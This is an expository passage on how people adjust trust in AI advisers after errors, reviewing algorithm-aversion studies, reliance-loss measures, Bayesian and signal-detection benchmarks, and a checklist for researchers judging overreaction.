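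Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* reports data on 221,000 decisions about insulin doses. When a dosing algorithm made a mistake, patients reduced their use of it by less than they increased it after making a mistake themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation predicts the opposite. A laboratory experiment produced both patterns, with one-off decisions favouring humans and repeated decisions favouring the algorithm. The value of learning may contribute to this difference, because only people who will face the same choice again have a reason to give the algorithm another chance. Lin's field results are also changes in use, so they depend on how many patients were near their threshold for using the algorithm as well as on how far their beliefs moved.

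According to *When Algorithms Err* (2023), the timing of an error no longer had a significant effect on reliance when users had more control over how to use the predictions. All-or-nothing choices may be part of the reason. If an early error leaves a user's belief in the AI a few points lower than a late one would, that difference can decide whether she uses the AI at all, but it should only slightly change how much weight she gives to a prediction she can adjust.

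### Relying on a good algorithm and a bad one

In all of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies the algorithm was the better forecaster, so any move away from it counted as a mistake. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, also tested an algorithm that was less accurate than the participants. They asked 288 students at Osaka University to forecast stock prices 30 days ahead and told them the average error of the algorithm that would advise them, which was 4.9% for half of the groups and 18.4% for the rest. Some students first practised on ten stocks and learned that their own average error was about 8%. Others also saw how the algorithm had done on those stocks.

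In one of the two main tasks, students made a forecast, saw the algorithm's forecast, and chose which one to submit. The table shows how often they submitted the algorithm's.

| Before the main task | Good algorithm | Bad algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 62% | 48% |
| Practice, own results shown | 48% | 20% |
| Practice, both sets of results shown | 55% | 28% |

A student who knows that her own error is 8%, and who can't tell in advance which stocks suit which forecaster, should always submit the good algorithm's forecast and never the bad one's. After practice, students relied more on the good algorithm than on the bad one, but the difference was far smaller than this benchmark requires. They relied too little on the good algorithm and too much on the bad one, so the results don't fit either a general aversion to algorithms or a general fondness for them.

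Only the second mistake made the students' forecasts much less accurate. Tse and colleagues found that relying less on the good algorithm after practice did not make forecasts significantly worse. With the bad algorithm, the average error of students who had seen their own results rose from 6.6% in their first forecasts to 7.8% in the ones they submitted.

In the other main task, students could submit any number. The right benchmark is then a weighted average of the two forecasts. If the forecasts' errors are unbiased and independent, the best weight for the algorithm is

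own error² / (own error² + algorithm's error²)

Given the errors that students knew about, the right weight is 74% for the good algorithm and 16% for the bad one. After practising and seeing only their own results, students moved 44% of the way to the good algorithm's forecast and 17% of the way to the bad one's. They gave the good algorithm too little weight and the bad one almost exactly the right weight, yet the bad algorithm made their final forecasts worse. Either the assumptions of independence and no bias are wrong, or students gave the algorithm the right weight on average but relied on it for the wrong stocks.

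### Separating how much people rely from when they rely

Guo and colleagues' framework separates relying on the AI too much or too little from relying on it at the wrong times. It applies to tasks in which a person makes her own judgement, sees the AI's, and chooses one of them. Her reliance level is the share of disagreements in which she chooses the AI's judgement.

The framework compares her results with three scores.

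1. The rational baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better.
2. The rational benchmark is the expected score of a decision-maker who knows how likely each side is to be right on each kind of case and picks the better one every time.
3. The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score that this decision-maker could reach if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.

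Guo and colleagues call the gap between the second and third scores reliance loss, which comes from relying too much or too little. The gap between the third score and the person's own is discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. They divide both losses by the difference between the rational benchmark and the rational baseline, which is the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

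Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so one of them is right each time. On 60 routine questions the AI is right 80% of the time, and on 40 unusual ones it is right 30% of the time. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers, which is the baseline. Following it on the routine questions and ignoring it on the unusual ones gives 76, which is the benchmark. Choosing case by case can therefore add at most 16 right answers.

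The user follows the AI on 45 routine questions and 25 unusual ones, and gets 57 right. Her reliance level is 70%, and the best level is 60%. A rational decision-maker who had to follow the AI 70 times would follow it on all 60 routine questions and ten of the unusual ones, and would get 72 right. Her reliance loss is (76 − 72)/16, or 0.25, and her discrimination loss is (72 − 57)/16, or 0.94. Nearly four fifths of her total loss comes from following the AI on the wrong questions.

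Now suppose an error by the AI makes her more cautious, and on the next 100 disagreements of the same kind she follows it only 60 times. Her reliance level is now exactly right, so her reliance loss is zero. But if she picks those 60 questions at random, she gets only 52 right, five fewer than before, even though a researcher who looked only at her reliance level would consider the change an improvement.

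Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In the first, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed this overreliance but found that it hurt performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. In the second, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI that was consistently better than they were. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so people could gain almost nothing by choosing case by case, and the experiment could reveal little about whether they chose well. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than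 those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

Researchers use data from the whole experiment to calculate how often the AI is right on each kind of case. The rational decision-maker in this framework knows these rates from the first question, so it does not learn from errors. A participant who has seen only ten answers can't know the rates, and she may draw the right conclusion from those ten and still show a large discrimination loss. To judge her reaction to an error, a researcher would have to replace this decision-maker with an observer who has seen only what she has seen, and compare her choices before and after the error with the ones that observer would make.

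Discrimination loss also has two possible sources, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, and the framework doesn't separate them. A person may misjudge which cases the AI gets right or which cases she would get right herself.

### Benchmarks for using advice

People who can combine their own judgement with the AI's don't face an all-or-nothing choice. Signal detection theory provides a benchmark for this. It treats each judgement as a noisy measurement of the evidence and describes a judge's ability by d′, the distance between the average measurements for the two possible answers, in units of the noise. If two judges' errors are independent, and each shows how strong the evidence looks to them, the best combination has

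combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

An unbiased judge who is right 75% of the time has a d′ of 1.35, and one who is right 78% of the time has a d′ of 1.54. Combining their judgments in the best way gives a d′ of 2.05, or 85% accuracy. If the AI's accuracy is 74% instead of 78%, the best combination is still 82% accurate. So the user from the start of this section, whose belief about the AI's accuracy falls from 78% to 74%, should hardly change how she uses the AI if it reports its confidence and she can weigh that against her own. Her use should collapse only if she has to choose one answer or the other without knowing how strong the evidence is.

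Bartlett and McCarley used signal detection theory as a benchmark for decisions made with an automated aid. They compared people's performance when using the aid with what various ways of combining the person's and the aid's judgements would achieve. This comparison measures how efficiently people use the aid's advice, but it doesn't measure how much their opinion of the aid should change after it errs.

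The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues compares how far a doctor's estimate of disease moves after an AI prediction with how far it should move. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), the 227 radiologists who examined chest X-rays in the experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* reports that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average.

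Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of disease. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to 50%. If she raises it only to 33%, she has given the prediction too little weight. She would reach 33% by applying Bayes' rule correctly if she thought the likelihood ratio was 2, perhaps because she has seen this AI make mistakes. Her estimate for one patient doesn't show whether she always gave the AI too little weight or lowered its weight too far after an error. To find out, a researcher needs to compare her responses to similar predictions before and after the error.

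Hospital records raise the same difficulty. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* examines an AI in everyday use for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery. Radiologists' disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The paper notes that they may have either learned something useful or become too ready to go along with the AI.

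## Testing a verdict against several observers

Suppose a user states her reliability belief before she starts and again after each of ten answers from an AI.

| Answer | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| Stated belief (%) | 80 | 82 | 84 | 85 | 72 | 75 | 78 | 80 | 82 | 70 | 73 |

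Her belief falls 13 points after the first error and 12 after the second, or 25 in total. It rises a total of 18 points across the eight right answers.

A static observer that starts at 80% with a prior strength of 4 begins with the equivalent of 3.2 right answers and 0.8 wrong ones. After three right answers its estimate of the AI's accuracy is 6.2/7, or 88.6%, and the first error lowers it to 6.2/8, or 77.5%. The estimate then climbs to 85.0% before the second error lowers it to 78.5%. The two drops total 17.6 percentage points, so the user reacted to errors about 1.4 times as strongly as this observer. The table repeats the calculation for two other prior strengths and for two change-point observers, which assume that the AI's accuracy can jump between any two answers to a new level drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

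| Observer | Total fall after errors | Total rise after right answers | User's fall ÷ observer's | User's rise ÷ observer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, n0 = 20 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Static, n0 = 4 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Static, n0 = 1 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Change-point, n0 = 20, hazard rate 5% | 20.2 | 14.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Change-point, n0 = 20, hazard rate 10% | 29.1 | 19.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

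Depending on which static observer is the benchmark, her reaction to the AI's errors ranges from a fourfold overreaction to a slight underreaction. Each static observer starts with an estimate of 80% and sees eight right answers out of ten, so its estimate rises as much as it falls and ends at 80%.

Pooling the user's reactions to errors and right answers can make her look perfect, because overreacting to one can cancel underreacting to the other. With a prior strength of 2.5, the observer moves 21.4 points in each direction, or 42.9 in all. The user moves 43 in all, but 17% too far after errors and 16% too little after right answers.

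Judged against any static observer that starts at 80%, the person gave errors 25/18, or about 1.4, times the weight they deserved relative to right answers. A researcher can report this ratio without knowing how strong the person's prior was, as long as the person had no reason to think the AI might change.

If she did have a reason, even that finding disappears. With a hazard rate of 5%, the observer falls further than it recovers, because an error may mean that the AI has got worse. It ends at 74.6%, close to her 73%, and her reactions to errors and to right answers are both about 1.2 times as strong as they should be. (The observer's rises are net figures. Its forecast dips slightly after the first right answer, since a jump before the next one would lead to a level of 50% on average.)

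### How much noise is in one record

People don't always give the same number for the same belief. Suppose each of the user's reports varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Her 25-point total depends on four reports, the ones just before and just after each error, so its standard error is about 10 points. Chance could easily explain the gap between her total and the 17.6 points of the observer with a prior strength of 4. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the gap between her total and the 6.3 points of the observer with a prior strength of 20, but one record with two errors is weak evidence even for that larger gap.

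Averaging over many users removes this kind of noise, but not the kind that comes from people being unsure how strong a piece of evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, propose that people usually know which way new information should move them but have only a rough idea of how far. People who know their estimate is rough will sensibly shift it towards a moderate value, so on average they treat weak evidence as stronger than it is and strong evidence as weaker than it is.

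The model measures the strength of evidence, *S*, as the size of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. People's average perceived strength is

k × S^β

where β is between 0 and 1. It is the variance of true strengths divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise in people's estimates. Someone who judged every strength exactly would have a β of 1, and someone who couldn't tell strong evidence from weak would have a β near 0.

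To test this, they returned to the poker-chip design with a much wider range of evidence. A computer picked one of two decks of cards at random, a green one with more of one suit or a purple one with more of the other. Participants saw one card and stated the probability of each deck. The majority suit made up between 50.5% and 95.3% of a deck. Earlier experiments of this type, which mostly found conservatism, had never used a majority below 60%.

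In a working-paper version that analyses 500 participants, Augenblick and colleagues estimate k at 0.88 and β at 0.76. People inferred too much from a card when the majority suit made up less than about 64% of the deck (a likelihood ratio of 1.8), and too little above that. They treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. The effect was larger in people whose answers varied more, as expected if imprecision causes it. However, Augenblick and colleagues warn that part of this link may be mechanical.

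The same pattern appeared in less artificial settings. Basketball fans who judged a team's chances after a basket overreacted in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and stock option markets also moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little, or about the right amount, near the end.

### What this predicts for a single AI error

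The table applies the fitted formula to the two-assistant examples. Each row gives the two accuracies a user thinks possible, the true likelihood ratio of an outcome, and the ratio people would act on if they treated AI answers like cards.

| Possible accuracies | Outcome | True ratio | Ratio acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 60% | error | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 95% or 60% | right answer | 1.58 | 1.63 |
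| 95% or 85% | error | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 95% or 85% | right answer | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| 70% or 60% | error | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 70% or 60% | right answer | 1.17 | 1.24 |

In the first section, one error should have lowered the accuracy the user expected from 90% to 75% under Bayes' rule, given her odds of 6 to 1 on the 95% assistant. If she acts on a likelihood ratio of 4.6, her estimate falls to 80%, which is what she reported. Her underreaction can therefore be explained without any special attitude to AI.

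If an AI is probably good, an error is strong evidence and a right answer is weak evidence. The model therefore predicts that people react too little to its errors and too much to its successes. It predicts overreaction to errors only where good and bad systems both make them often, as in the 70% or 60% case. So two studies of the same people can reach opposite verdicts if errors are stronger evidence in one than in the other. If people do overreact to rare errors by a good AI, this kind of imprecision can't be the cause, and some other cause must outweigh it.

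The switching point of 1.8 shouldn't be applied unchanged to AI. It varied even with deck size, from a majority suit of 61% with 337 cards to 68% with 1,665. The estimates also come from decks in which the two suits were equally informative, unlike the right and wrong answers of a good AI. The theory assumes that people attend to the evidence, and Augenblick and colleagues note that it doesn't cover cases where people ignore very weak information. Participants who leave a belief unchanged after a right answer may be ignoring it in this way. According to *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, people who neglect several features of a situation at once may not necessarily show the pattern either. An AI error has several such features, including how hard the question was and how confident the AI sounded.

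The verdict may also depend on whether researchers ask for an inference ("Is this the good version or the bad one?") or a forecast ("Will the next answer be right?"). Fan, Liang and Peng (2021), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, compared the two in the same information environment and found that participants underreacted when they made inferences. Augenblick and colleagues cite their work as evidence that other kinds of question may produce overreaction. Most of the studies of AI errors described so far asked for something close to a forecast, so experiments with decks of cards may be a poor guide to them.

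### A test that needs no prior strength

Augenblick and colleagues couldn't calculate what a Bayesian would have believed in their betting and option data, so they used a test that doesn't require knowing how the evidence arises. Movement is the sum of a person's squared changes in belief about one event. Uncertainty is *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the person's current probability of the event. For a Bayesian, movement must equal the reduction in uncertainty on average.

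Suppose a user says there is an 80% chance that the AI will solve a particular problem, and then sees the result. Her uncertainty drops from 0.16 to zero. Her squared movement is 0.2², or 0.04, if the AI succeeds, and 0.8², or 0.64, if it fails. With an 80% chance of success, the average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which matches the drop in uncertainty, as it should. If she also swings from 80% to 70% and back before seeing the result, she adds 0.02 to her movement without becoming any surer. A group of users who did this regularly would have moved too much.

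A researcher can't use the test on the ten-answer record, because each report is about the next answer, so the event changes every time. The test would work in a study that repeatedly asked about a single later problem, but it assumes that people's starting beliefs are right on average. If users initially give the AI an 80% chance of solving the problem and it solves only 60% of such problems, average movement is 0.28, and users who were merely too optimistic at the start will appear to overreact.

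### When people distrust the evidence

A user who barely reacts to an error may doubt the report of the error. Corner and colleagues raised this defence for the subjects of the poker-chip experiments. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give it a form that makes testable predictions. In their model a person is told how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis, but gives that account a weight of only τ (tau), her trust in it. She gives the rest to an alternative account of her own and applies Bayes' rule to the mixture:

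probability used = τ × stated probability + (1 − τ) × alternative probability

Suppose the user, who puts the odds that the assistant is strong at 6 to 1, reads in a log that it made an error. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the log is sound and a 20% chance that it marks answers wrong at random half the time. For her, a strong assistant gets an error mark with probability 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.14, and a weak one with probability 0.42. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, instead of the 8 it would be if she fully trusted the log. Her probability that the assistant's next answer is correct should fall from 90% to 83%, so if she says 80%, she has overreacted. Someone who fully trusts the log would judge that she has underreacted, because by that standard her estimate should fall to 75%.

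The error mark should also lower her trust in the log. She expected a sound log to mark one answer in ten as wrong and a worthless log to mark half of them as wrong, so the chance that the log is sound drops from 80% to 44%. If she had been undecided between a strong and a weak assistant, it would have dropped only to 64%. People who think well of an AI therefore have more reason to doubt a report that it failed. Noor and Yang show that limited trust can produce a form of confirmation bias in someone who always follows Bayes' rule, depending on the person's alternative explanation for the information.

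This defence is useful only if it cannot excuse every response. Noor and Yang identify what distinguishes a distrustful Bayesian from someone who weighs evidence badly. For a person who fully trusts the stated probabilities, only their ratio matters. If strong assistants err 0.5% of the time and weak ones 4%, the likelihood ratio of an error is still 8, so an error should shift this person's odds exactly as before. It shifts the distrustful user's odds much less, because an error from either assistant is now so rare that a worthless log is the more likely explanation.

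| Updater | Chance of a strong assistant after an error, rates of 5% and 40% | The same, rates of 0.5% and 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 43% | 43% |
| 80% trust in the log | 67% | 83% |
| Full trust, but uses only the square root of the ratio | 68% | 68% |

All three start at 86%. With the first pair of error rates, the distrustful user and the poor updater are almost indistinguishable, but with the second pair they differ by 15 points. A study that states the error rates and varies how rare errors are could test the defence. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* is a theoretical paper and reports no such study, though it cites an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as if they weren't completely confident in the stated information.

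Overreaction is harder to defend on these grounds. An alternative account in which the evidence is uninformative about the AI, like the worthless log, produces underreaction whatever the stated probabilities are. To justify overreaction, the user has to suspect that errors are more informative than she was told, for example that strong assistants never err. That suspicion can justify overreaction for one set of stated probabilities, but Noor and Yang prove that no single alternative account makes a person overreact to surprising evidence under every set.

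### Three types of user

Studies usually report an average, but people differ a good deal. Guo and Yang sorted the 39 people in their drone study into three types. Bayesian decision makers adjust their trust much as the model predicts, oscillators' trust swings widely, and disbelievers hardly trust the system at all. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found the same three types in a task where each decision affected the next. They report that disbelievers expected less of the robot from the start and that oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers.

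*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) is the largest of these studies. Its 130 participants steered a moving circle back to a target while an automated detector searched drone photographs for threats. The detector was right between 62% and 70% of the time. After each of 100 trials, participants learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

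To find the types, Chung and Yang first fitted Guo and Yang's model to each person, with separate weights for successes and failures. They then scored each person on the average logarithm of the person's trust ratings and on the typical error of the model's predictions, and used a standard clustering method to group people with similar scores. They settled on three groups because adding more improved the fit only a little.

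| Type | People | Typical prediction error | Fitted weight of a success | Fitted weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 0.057 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.064 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.243 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

A person is called "Bayesian" here if a flexible model fits her well and her trust is fairly high, even if she doesn't match an ideal observer. The model fits disbelievers nearly as well, although the average fitted weight they give a failure is 15 times the weight they give a success. They differ from the Bayesian group mainly in their low trust.

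The average Bayesian decision maker also starts with fitted tallies of 232 and 128. Given the weights in the table, these amount to a prior strength of between 160 and 190 answers, so a single failure would lower her trust by only a third of a point out of 100. Few people could have been that sure about a detector they had just first used. The tallies are probably this large because of the fitting method, which uses their size to set both how scattered a person's ratings should be and how slowly they should move. Very steady ratings are therefore enough to produce a large tally.

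Oscillators aren't necessarily irrational. Some may use the rating scale carelessly, while others may think the detector's reliability could change at any moment, which would make large swings correct. The model assumes constant reliability, so it fits both groups badly and can't distinguish between them.

### Averages that match nobody

An average can match the observer even if no individual does. If the benchmark fall is 10 points, and half of the users fall by 20 while the rest don't move, the average matches the benchmark even though half of the users overreact and the other half underreact. Strickland and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in the ship experiments, where the model with the best total score wasn't the best one for most participants.

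The reverse can also happen. Imagine that everyone sees the ten answers from the start of this section and updates perfectly, but half of them have a prior strength of 1 and half a prior strength of 20. Their total falls after errors are 27.7 and 6.3 points, which average 17.0. A researcher who assumes a prior strength of 4 for everyone expects 17.6 and concludes that the group reacts almost exactly as it should. Judged individually against the same benchmark, half of them appear to react 1.6 times as strongly as they should and the other half about a third as strongly. The two halves differ only in how firmly they held their first opinion. The researcher would need to have measured each person's prior strength separately to call them overreactors and underreactors.

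### A procedure for authors and readers

Researchers have to choose an observer, but they can show readers how much the verdict depends on that choice. If a paper gives the outcomes in order, along with the beliefs people reported, readers can do much of this checking themselves.

1. State the observer's assumptions before looking at how people revised their beliefs. These are the starting belief and its strength, the hazard rate and the likely new level after a jump, the likelihood of each kind of error under good and bad systems, and what the person could see and had reason to believe. Say whether each assumption comes from participants' own answers, from the instructions or from a guess.
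2. Report reactions to errors and to successes separately, and show how individuals are spread around the average. For the user with the ten answers, a pooled figure could have hidden an overreaction to errors entirely.
3. Vary the prior strength and the hazard rate together, over the whole range that participants could reasonably have had in mind, and publish all the results. Varying only the prior strength would have suggested that this user gives errors too much weight relative to right answers whatever one assumes.
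4. Run the analysis on simulated people whose way of updating is known, with the rounding, noise and exclusions of the real data. A perfect updater with a prior strength of 20 who rounds to the nearest ten would report 80% all the way through the ten answers, and the analysis would score her as ignoring errors. The updating slope needs the same check, since noisy estimates of prior strength can pull it well below 1. Simulated overreactors should go in as well, to find out whether the study could have detected them.
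5. Name the assumptions under which the verdict reverses. For the ten-answer record, and leaving noise aside, an author could write: "She overreacted to errors if she took the AI's reliability to be constant and her starting belief was worth more than about 1.5 answers. If it was worth 20 answers but she thought the AI might jump to any level, she overreacted only if she put the chance of a jump below about 7% per answer."
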